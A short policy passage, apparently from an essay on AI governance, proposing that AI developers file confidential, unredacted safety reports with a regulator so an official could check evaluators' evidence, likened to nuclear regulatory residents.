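Government access would help most with redactions. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that developers file confidential, unredacted safety reports with a regulator, and that someone other than the developer settle disputes over what to withhold. An official could then check whether METR's evidence about Anthropic supported the published conclusion, while the evidence stayed secret from competitors. The official would not have to be as good at testing models as METR, and could hire METR to help, much as NRC residents call on specialists from the regional office.
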